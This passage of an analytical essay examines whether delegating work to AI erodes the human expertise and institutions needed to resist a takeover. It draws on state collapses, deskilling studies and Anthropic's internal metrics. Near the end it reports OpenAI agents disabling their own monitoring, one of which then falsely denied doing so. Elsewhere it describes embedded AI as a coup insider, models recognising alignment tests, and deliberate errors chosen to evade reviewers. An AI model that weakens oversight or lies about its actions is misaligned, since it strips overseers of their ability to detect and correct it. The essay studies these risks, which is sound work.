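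The US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later judged the withdrawal of troops and contractors to be the most important cause of the Afghan forces' collapse. The withdrawal ended the help that kept Afghan aircraft flying, which the rest of the forces' operations depended on. Deskilling, in which people lose an ability they once had, explains less of the collapse, because the Afghan forces had never learned to keep the aircraft flying by themselves.

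Observers knew about most of the weaknesses behind this failure but misjudged how fast they would combine. Inspectors had reported for years that some listed soldiers did not exist. In January 2021 the American command that trained the Afghan air force warned that none of the force's aircraft would stay fit for combat for more than a few months without contractors. Yet in June US intelligence agencies reportedly thought that the government could last six to twelve months after the Americans left. President Biden said in July that a complete Taliban takeover was "highly unlikely". General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said afterwards that he had seen nothing to suggest a collapse in eleven days.

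### Damascus, 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government also fell in eleven days. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-western province of Idlib. They took Aleppo within three days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on the 8th, by which time Assad had left for Russia. Some government units fought near Hama, but many others took off their uniforms and went home.

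Assad and his father had protected themselves from coups more thoroughly than almost any other rulers. Relatives and members of their Alawite minority held the key commands, several intelligence services watched the officers and one another, and the best-equipped divisions guarded the capital. These precautions worked against disloyal officers, and no coup succeeded in the family's 54 years in power.

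The Syrian army had been shrinking since the civil war began in 2011. By most estimates it lost around half its men to death and desertion in the first few years, and by 2015 it was close to defeat. Russian aircraft, Iranian officers and fighters from the Lebanese movement Hezbollah rescued it. Over the next nine years inflation reduced the value of soldiers' wages to almost nothing, and many of them lived on bribes. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah. Assad raised the pay of career soldiers by half on 4 December, four days before he fled.

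Foreign governments noticed the poverty and the dependence, but most of them thought Assad had won. The front lines had barely moved since 2020, and the Arab League had readmitted Syria in 2023. But the army had not fought a large battle for over four years, so the stable front lines were little evidence of how well it would fight.

### Inside and outside threats

The toy model helps explain why a decaying army can be helpless against rebels without being any easier to overthrow from within. Suppose an army has a strength of 10, and a tenth of it mutinies. The mutineers have a strength of 1 and the loyal troops 9, so the coup's chance of success is 1/10. If years of neglect halve the quality of every unit, both sides weaken equally, to 0.5 and 4.5, and the chance is still 1/10.

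A rebel force recruits and arms itself separately from the army. With a strength of 1, its chance of winning is about 9 per cent against the healthy army and 17 per cent against the decayed one.

De Bruin's data are consistent with this, since she finds only a weak link between a military's strength and the success of coups against its government. Military decay can still lead to more coup attempts by angering soldiers, as it did in Mali, or make a coup easier if it weakens loyal units the most. But the second premise's claim about armies holds mainly for outside attackers. Stopping an attack from within depends more on who has a reason to resist and whether they are close enough to do so.

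"Inside" has a wider meaning here than it did for Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning. It includes a colonel, who already has the state's weapons and soldiers who are used to obeying him.

An AI system that ran an army's supplies or communications would be an insider in the same sense, because people would already have given it the passwords. An AI system that had escaped from its developer and was working from rented computers would be closer to the Taliban, an outside force that had to fight its way to the capital.

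Like Mali's mutineers, the embedded system would have an insider's access, but unpaid wages and lost training would not weaken it as they weaken human plotters and the rest of the army. Halving the human forces would therefore raise its chance of success, much as it would for rebels, and by more if the system had gained some of those forces' strength by taking over their work.

A government could try counterbalancing, with separate AI systems watching one another. The guards in De Bruin's cases resisted because they expected to lose their positions under a new ruler, but copies of the same AI model might have no such reason to resist one another. Dividing the forces would also offer little protection if the army, the police and the presidential guard all bought their command software from one company.

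The presidential guard may be the closest human equivalent to an embedded AI system. Rulers give it the best equipment and station it beside them because they trust it more than the army. That trust can be a mistake, as it was in Niger, where the guard led by General Tchiani deposed the president.

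## How people lose skills they hand to machines

The second premise covers expertise as well as institutions and armies. Purges should be a good test of it because they remove experts along with rivals, but there seems to be no study of whether coups succeed more often after a country has lost its experts. The most closely related evidence is mixed.

### Expertise and coups

By September 2016, two months after a failed coup, Turkey's government had purged more than 2,500 military officers, including at least 119 generals and admirals. Orbach (2016) warned in *What Coup-Proofing Will Do to Turkey's Military* that the army was losing its capacity to fight a long campaign in Syria. Iraq's army lost capacity in a similar way under Maliki. Such purges leave an army weaker against outside enemies, but they can also make a coup harder. According to a commentary on China in War on the Rocks, purged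 officers lose the colleagues, staff and standing they would need to organise against a leader. A purge therefore takes skill away from possible plotters as well as from possible defenders.

Better training doesn't reliably protect a government either. In *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster found in worldwide data from 1950 to 2004 that military academies raised the risk of coup attempts, mainly in non-democracies. They suggest that cadets pick up shared political views and make friends they can later trust with a plot. About two weeks after the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's government announced that it would close its military academies, apparently out of the same worry.

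Scholars have disagreed about this for decades. As Böhmelt and his co-authors recount, Samuel Huntington thought professional soldiers would stay out of politics, while Samuel Finer thought they might come to serve an abstract idea of the state and turn against its government. James Quinlivan argued that skilled officers see more clearly how a coup could fail, and that they rely on detailed plans that security services can discover. The academy data fit Finer's view better, at least in dictatorships. But the data cover coup attempts, not whether they succeeded, and academies teach loyalties as well as skills, so they are a poor measure of expertise alone.

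The civilian evidence is also indirect. Ecuador's government had lost its skilled bank regulators before the coup of January 2000, and their absence probably made the economic crisis worse. Nothing suggests that better regulators could have stopped the junior officers once they began the coup.

The claim that lost expertise makes coups succeed therefore has very little direct support. Expertise may still matter a great deal before a coup attempt, because people need it to judge what a powerful system is doing. Delegation to AI could do most of its damage at that stage. Psychologists have studied how automation affects skill for more than forty years.

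### The ironies of automation

The classic account is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, usually watching the machine and taking over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that this makes the operator's job harder.

An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. He will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires unusual skill.

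An operator's understanding of the plant also fades when a machine runs it. People find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they only really acquire this kind by using it and seeing the result. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to respond to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good control system may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to tell when a computer decides badly if it was installed because it makes better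 decisions than they do.

The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Some operators resist giving up their skills, however. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

People who hand a task to a machine can lose the skill, never acquire it, or keep it but stop using it because the machine is usually right. These problems need different remedies. Practice may bring back a skill that has faded, but someone who never learned it needs to be taught. Neither practice nor teaching helps an inspector who could spot a fault but doesn't look.

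### Losing a skill

Airline pilots have worked with good automation for longer than almost anyone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2014 study in which Stephen Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation, and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it can't show that automation caused the weakness.

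The best-known study of AI and lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. After the tool was introduced, whether they used it depended on the date of the colonoscopy. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

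The study compared two periods at centres that all adopted the tool, so it was not a randomised experiment. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

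Another result makes the fall harder to interpret. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies done with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials elsewhere had found that AI tools raise detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become worse even with the tool's help, the new patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the difference may be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy hardly changed.

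If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention on the days without it, rather than lost the ability to see growths. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that the doctors became less motivated and focused. Their data stop after three months, so nobody knows whether detection recovered.

Randomised experiments can rule out differences between patients or periods, but most are very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three, with 1,222 people in total, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In one of them, 667 people worked through fraction problems, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant with access to the answers. The researchers removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had lost it solved 71 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the others. Those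 who had lost it also skipped slightly more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but that difference could be due to chance.

An earlier version of the experiment produced a much wider gap, 57 per cent against 74, but part of it was probably an artefact. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with an AI assistant could pass that test by copying its answers.

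These sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the test came straight afterwards. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so some people may simply have been annoyed at losing their help. Trattner distinguishes the immediate effect of having or losing a tool from a lasting change in what people can do alone. A driver whose satnav dies halfway through a journey may be lost for an hour without having forgotten how to read a map. Liu and colleagues' own experiments can't show a lasting change, but they cite one trial with undergraduates that did find a lasting drop after AI-assisted coursework.

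### Never acquiring it

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people use AI to do something they have not yet learned. In a trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, they randomly gave half of 52 programmers an AI assistant. All the programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them, and then took a quiz on it without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the rest, and they had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

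The programmers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Four left all the coding to it, finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65 per cent. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. In its summary of the trial, Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill.

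In the researchers' first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only brought that down to about 25 per cent.

Research on schools covers longer periods. Trattner describes a randomised trial in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better than other students on mathematics practice problems, but worse once the AI was taken away. A version that tutored students instead of simply giving them answers removed most of the harm. The longest study followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. Those who took up AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance exams. The study was not randomised, so the researchers had to assume that these students would otherwise have progressed like classmates who took up AI later.

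Other results are less worrying or harder to interpret:

- Trattner cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which people made a series of linked decisions. AI improved their performance while they had it and made no detectable difference afterwards.
- *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports much the same for a board game. Players who explained their reasoning to the AI on at least 40 per cent of their turns later did better than people who had never had its help.
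- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and the researchers varied how much it cost to ask for help. People asked more often when help was cheap, and those who asked did worse later. But they had chosen to ask, so they may have been struggling already.

The best evidence that AI can build skill comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised experiments at a teaching hospital in China. The 576 participants were medical trainees learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first experiment, some trainees studied ten cases on which an AI system had outlined the suspicious spot, measured its features and estimated the chance of cancer. Others studied the same cases without these additions. When both groups then diagnosed 30 new scans alone, the trainees who had learned with AI got 71.0 per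 cent right, compared with 67.8 per cent for the others. In the second experiment, trainees who had AI for their first 15 diagnoses and then lost it did better on the remaining 15 than trainees who never had it. In both experiments, the test came soon after the training.

These results conflict less than they seem to. AI did the most harm when it supplied finished answers, and the least when people had to draw their own conclusions from the evidence. The AI showed the trainees in China where to look, but they had to make every diagnosis. Delegation is more like the case of the programmers who left all the coding to the assistant. An office that adopts AI to save labour has little reason to choose a tool that leaves the reasoning to its staff.

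### Trusting the machine too much

People can also miss a fault that they have the skill to find. In the first lung-cancer experiment, some trainees had AI only while making diagnoses. Their overall accuracy rose from 67.8 to 75.5 per cent because they raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they caught fell from about 79 to 71 per cent. Presumably they accepted the system's incorrect classification of dangerous spots as harmless. Trainees who had also learned with AI beforehand showed no such fall, so some knowledge of how the system analyses scans may protect against this.

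Expecting help can have a similar effect. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast scans in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Trattner mentions another experiment, in which flawed AI fact-checks made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they were using the fact-checks.

Excessive trust should be easier to cure than lost skill, since a person who still has the skill can use it as soon as the machine is gone. But a person overseeing an AI system always has the system in front of them. An experienced auditor who has seen ten thousand correct payments may approve the next one without reading it, which makes them look the same to an observer as one who no longer understands the accounts.

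### Doing a task and judging it

An overseer can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who could never design a bridge can test one by driving loaded lorries across it, and a computer can check a mathematical proof that its user could not have found. The overseer's own skill hardly matters in these cases because they can rely on an outside test.

Many of the tasks governments might delegate have no such test. If an AI system recommends closing a bank or moving a regiment, the reviewer has to know what a good recommendation looks like. People mostly learn this by making such decisions and seeing the results. Bainbridge's operators had the same difficulty. They could only judge whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable, and even that required knowing how the plant should behave.

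In the programmers' quiz, the gap between the groups was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on questions about finding errors in it. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive. An overseer needs both skills, but following a piece of work is little use to someone who can't see what is wrong with it. Casner's pilots had a similar weakness. They could still control the aircraft, but they were less good at noticing that an instrument had failed. People can apparently keep the skill of doing something while their judgement gets worse, even though an organisation that turns its staff into supervisors is relying on their judgement.

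*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a task that requires only judgement. Over a month, 67 people decided whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 per cent while they used it, but by week four their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 per cent lower than at the start.

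The evidence for this is weak. Rani and colleagues also tested people before each conversation, and those scores did not change significantly. People who had lost the ability to spot fake news should have done worse on those tests too. The participants may instead have been tired, or still relying on the chatbot they had just used. The study also had no comparison group that went through the month without AI.

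In the lung-cancer experiment, He and colleagues measured how well trainees judged the AI system's advice. Trainees who had learned with AI rejected 15.5 per cent of its correct advice, compared with 22.8 per cent for those who had learned without it. Both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong advice. When the researchers counted the system as predicting cancer only if it was at least 95 per cent sure, the trainees who had learned with AI also rejected more of the wrong advice, 81 per cent compared with 71. So judgement can improve alongside skill, although the size of the improvement depends on how sure the system must be before its output counts as a cancer prediction.

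The AI systems in all these experiments made accidental mistakes, so none of the experiments tests how well people catch deliberate ones. A misaligned system trying to mislead its overseers could choose errors they were unlikely to recognise, and an overseer who catches four out of five accidental mistakes might catch very few deliberate ones.

### From one person to an institution

An institution can keep a skill that most of its members lose. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs of reliance on AI in their practice records. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the entry lists for two leading international competitions. Those competitions forbid AI, so they may select people who used it to learn more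 rather than to avoid learning. An employer could do something similar by testing recruits without AI. The study is observational, and its measure of reliance on AI is indirect.

A few good experts might be enough to judge a system's work, but too few to replace it. Imagine a tax office where 200 inspectors used to check 40,000 returns a month. It gives the work to AI and keeps its ten best inspectors, who check a random 2,000 of the returns, or 5 per cent. If a fault corrupts one return in a hundred, about 20 bad ones will turn up in their sample, and they will probably notice. But if somebody uses the system to alter just four returns, the chance that even one of them is in the sample is:

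1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

The office has kept most of its ability to catch common faults but lost most of its ability to catch rare, deliberate ones. The inspectors could handle only a twentieth of the work without the system, so even if they correctly judged that something was alarming, they would have a strong reason not to switch it off.

An institution can also lose a skill without any individual getting worse at it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the 1980s were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Suppose a profession has 100 experts, spread evenly over careers of 30 years, and AI takes over the junior work from which newcomers learn. If nobody new qualifies, the most experienced will leave first, and 67 experts will remain after ten years and 33 after twenty. For most of that time the profession could start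 training people again, but after thirty years no one would be left to teach them. Afghanistan's air force differs from this example because it relied on foreign contractors and never had enough experts of its own.

Current statistics would be slow to reveal this kind of loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption, which cover millions of people, mostly record the use of skills people already have and give little indication of whether the next generation is acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but they involve few people. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

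Evidence about whole organisations is scarce. Sundaresan and Guler (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendation Tools and Experiential Learning in Clinical Care*, studied California emergency departments that adopted software to advise doctors on treatment. Departments usually lose fewer patients as they gain experience, but this link weakened significantly after the software arrived. The researchers conclude that the departments were learning less from their cases. They expected a stronger effect where cases were easy and similar, because staff would rely on the software more, and found evidence that both difficulty and variety mattered.

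Another possible explanation is that the software immediately gave inexperienced departments some of the knowledge that others had gained over years. Experience would then make less difference to the death rate even if nobody's skills had declined. The hospitals also weren't randomly assigned to adopt the software. The study shows that the link between an organisation's experience and its results can change when it delegates decisions, but it leaves open whether the staff could still cope without the software.

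Keeping only a few experts also creates a political risk. A president who wanted to hide payments from the tax office would once have had to deceive or replace many of its 200 inspectors, any of whom might have talked. Now he would have to deceive or replace at most ten. The office could keep all the expertise it needs for ordinary supervision and still become much easier to capture.

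## AI systems that build and check other AI systems

AI companies already use AI to build and check their next AI systems, which puts them in something like that tax office's position. If the third premise is right that delegation weakens the institutions and expertise people would need to resist a takeover, these companies should be among the first places where this happens. Anthropic has published detailed figures about its own delegation.

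### How much work Anthropic has handed over

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. They increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code themselves, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public shortly after the filing, so it had an incentive to look productive, although it also risked lawsuits if it misled investors.

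Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase. That is probably an underestimate, because the system that credits lines to Claude misses some of them, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders were already citing 90 per cent or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. Part of the apparent rise between May and September may therefore come from a different way of counting.

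In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the later figure of 45 measures the same thing, the amount of code merged per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Anthropic says even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, argues that the eightfold rise means engineers have changed what they use code for, though some of his colleagues disagree. If coding once took half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code still needs as much planning and discussion as before, then even instant coding could only double her output. Engineers may, for example, be trying out many ideas that nobody would have bothered to program in 2024.

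*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) explains that AI that "leads" makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, than AI that "collaborates".

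Anthropic measures its delegation of work to Claude partly by having a Claude model judge which coding sessions succeed. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. If Claude tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, the judge may miss it too, which would make the measured success rate too high.

### What a reviewer can still read

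If an engineer needed an hour a day to read all her colleagues' code in 2024, the same hour at the same speed would now cover about 2 per cent of their code, because they produce 45 times as much. At the spring's rate, she could have read an eighth. Hiring more engineers wouldn't help, because the 45-fold increase is per engineer, so each new reader would also produce 45 times as much code as an engineer did in 2024.

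This is the worst case. The engineer now writes little code herself, so she has more time to read. If she used to write for four hours a day and read for one, and now reads for all five, she gets through 5/45 of the code, or 11 per cent. She can also choose to read the more important code first, such as the code that controls passwords, before throwaway experiments. If most of the extra code is experimental, as Kwa's argument suggests it could be, nobody may need to read most of it.

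She also hasn't necessarily lost any skill, unlike the people in the deskilling experiments. She could find the faults if she had the time.

However, some faults are visible only to someone who reads two changes together. One change might let a program accept larger files, while another, made weeks later, relies on files being small. An engineer who reads a random 1/45 of the changes has a 1 in 2,025 chance (1/45 × 1/45) of reading both. In 2024 she would have read both, although she might not have noticed the conflict.

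Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. On days when everything worked, one employee enjoyed the work less than one might expect, because their own contribution seemed not to matter. On days when everything broke, the employee said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one person's account, but it describes a loss of understanding that counting lines of code would not reveal.

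### Automated review, tests and proofs

Engineers read every line of code to make sure it is safe. If machines can check code better than tired engineers can, a company might be safer when its engineers read only 2 per cent of the code than when they read all of it.

At Anthropic, Claude now checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When the company ran this reviewer on its past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The test included only bugs that very good engineers had missed, so it shows that Claude adds something to human review, but not that Claude could replace it. A replacement would also have to catch the bugs that people used to catch, and the test didn't measure that. A clean review from Claude means that one model found nothing wrong, which is less reassuring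 if a similar model wrote the change.

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, so they give little evidence about how it handles inputs that nobody tried. For some work that is enough. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anyone can confirm the improvement by counting the errors, without reading the fixes. But counting errors would not show whether one of the fixes had also loosened a rule about who may open customers' files.

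Testing an AI model is harder than testing ordinary software because the model may behave differently if it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it thinks it is not being observed.

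A machine-checked proof gives the firmest guarantee of the three. It shows that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. A small, trusted piece of software checks each step, so it doesn't matter whether an honest engineer or a misaligned AI system wrote the proof. Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

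The proofs for one of these libraries, for a family of computer chips called RISC-V, show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or show that the library does what its users want. Somebody still has to choose which properties to prove and read their precise statements. That is usually far less work than reading the code, so proofs could restore much of the oversight that the engineer lost, even over large amounts of ordinary code. But nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a mathematical statement that a computer could check, so we can't yet use proofs to verify an AI model's goals.

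### What outsiders can see

People outside Anthropic depend on what the company shows them, whereas its engineers can at least open a file that worries them. The best recent test of how much outsiders can learn came in 2026, when Anthropic let METR look inside the company.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

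METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. Scores on an index that combines many such tests rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress.

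METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster by revealing confidential details. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow Anthropic down. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them, so the public knows roughly where the gaps are.

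Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing ways to make faster progress could make the race between companies worse. But it means the public has to trust METR, which has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

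METR found things that outsiders would otherwise have missed. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two, and it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

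The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had argued in May that the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support its conclusion.

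Experts without inside access did worse. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

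A doubling of progress could also mean that the people being overseen work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out, although she had not seen the redacted evidence. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Computing power didn't grow any faster than before, so better methods must have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

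Rate of new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster. That is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff informally report, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and her model is very rough. If she is right, an outside inspector who visits monthly now has to catch up on what would once have been ten months of work.

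Some of the remedies would give outsiders more access. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment but repeated another writer's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer published a measure of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, as OpenAI had done in November. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies agree limits on such measures and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out drawbacks, including that this one does not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn much of how to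 write code and act as assistants.

Even with full access to an AI system, inspectors may not know what to look for when assessing the most important risk, which is that the system would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for finding this out. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it what the test rewards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

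### Whether AI can judge safety research

Companies might fill that gap by having AI do the safety research as well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model at its best. Two people closed about 23 per cent of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring.

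The scoring made a big difference because the agents could try an idea, see its score and try again. Most proposals for making AI safer come without a score, so somebody has to judge whether they are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' ability to make this judgement on 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

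A score of 60 per cent is close to chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time. If ten models guessed independently, at least one would reach 60 per cent roughly a third of the time. Newer models did not improve on that score. In a rerun described in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang found scores near chance, including one below it.

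A company that let models choose its safety research would be trusting a judgement it could not verify. The experts' labels may be wrong, since people disagreed with them nearly a quarter of the time. A model might have good reasons for preferring another proposal, but nobody has shown that it does.

Models seem better at smaller decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and had its models suggest a next step. A Claude model that was shown how each session ended rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 per cent of the time. A model could therefore give a useful second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but it might be a poor replacement for a researcher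 whose work is going well.

People still have to do much of the judging, and AI is adding to that work. Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

People can also watch the agents while they work, usually with software that records what they do and flags anything suspicious. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken this monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing this. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" form of persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

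Neither case shows that an agent was seeking power. An agent trying to finish a task may treat monitoring as an obstacle, much as a factory worker might tape over a noisy alarm. The tape would also muffle the alarm in a fire. OpenAI discovered what had happened and told the public, so its oversight had not failed completely.

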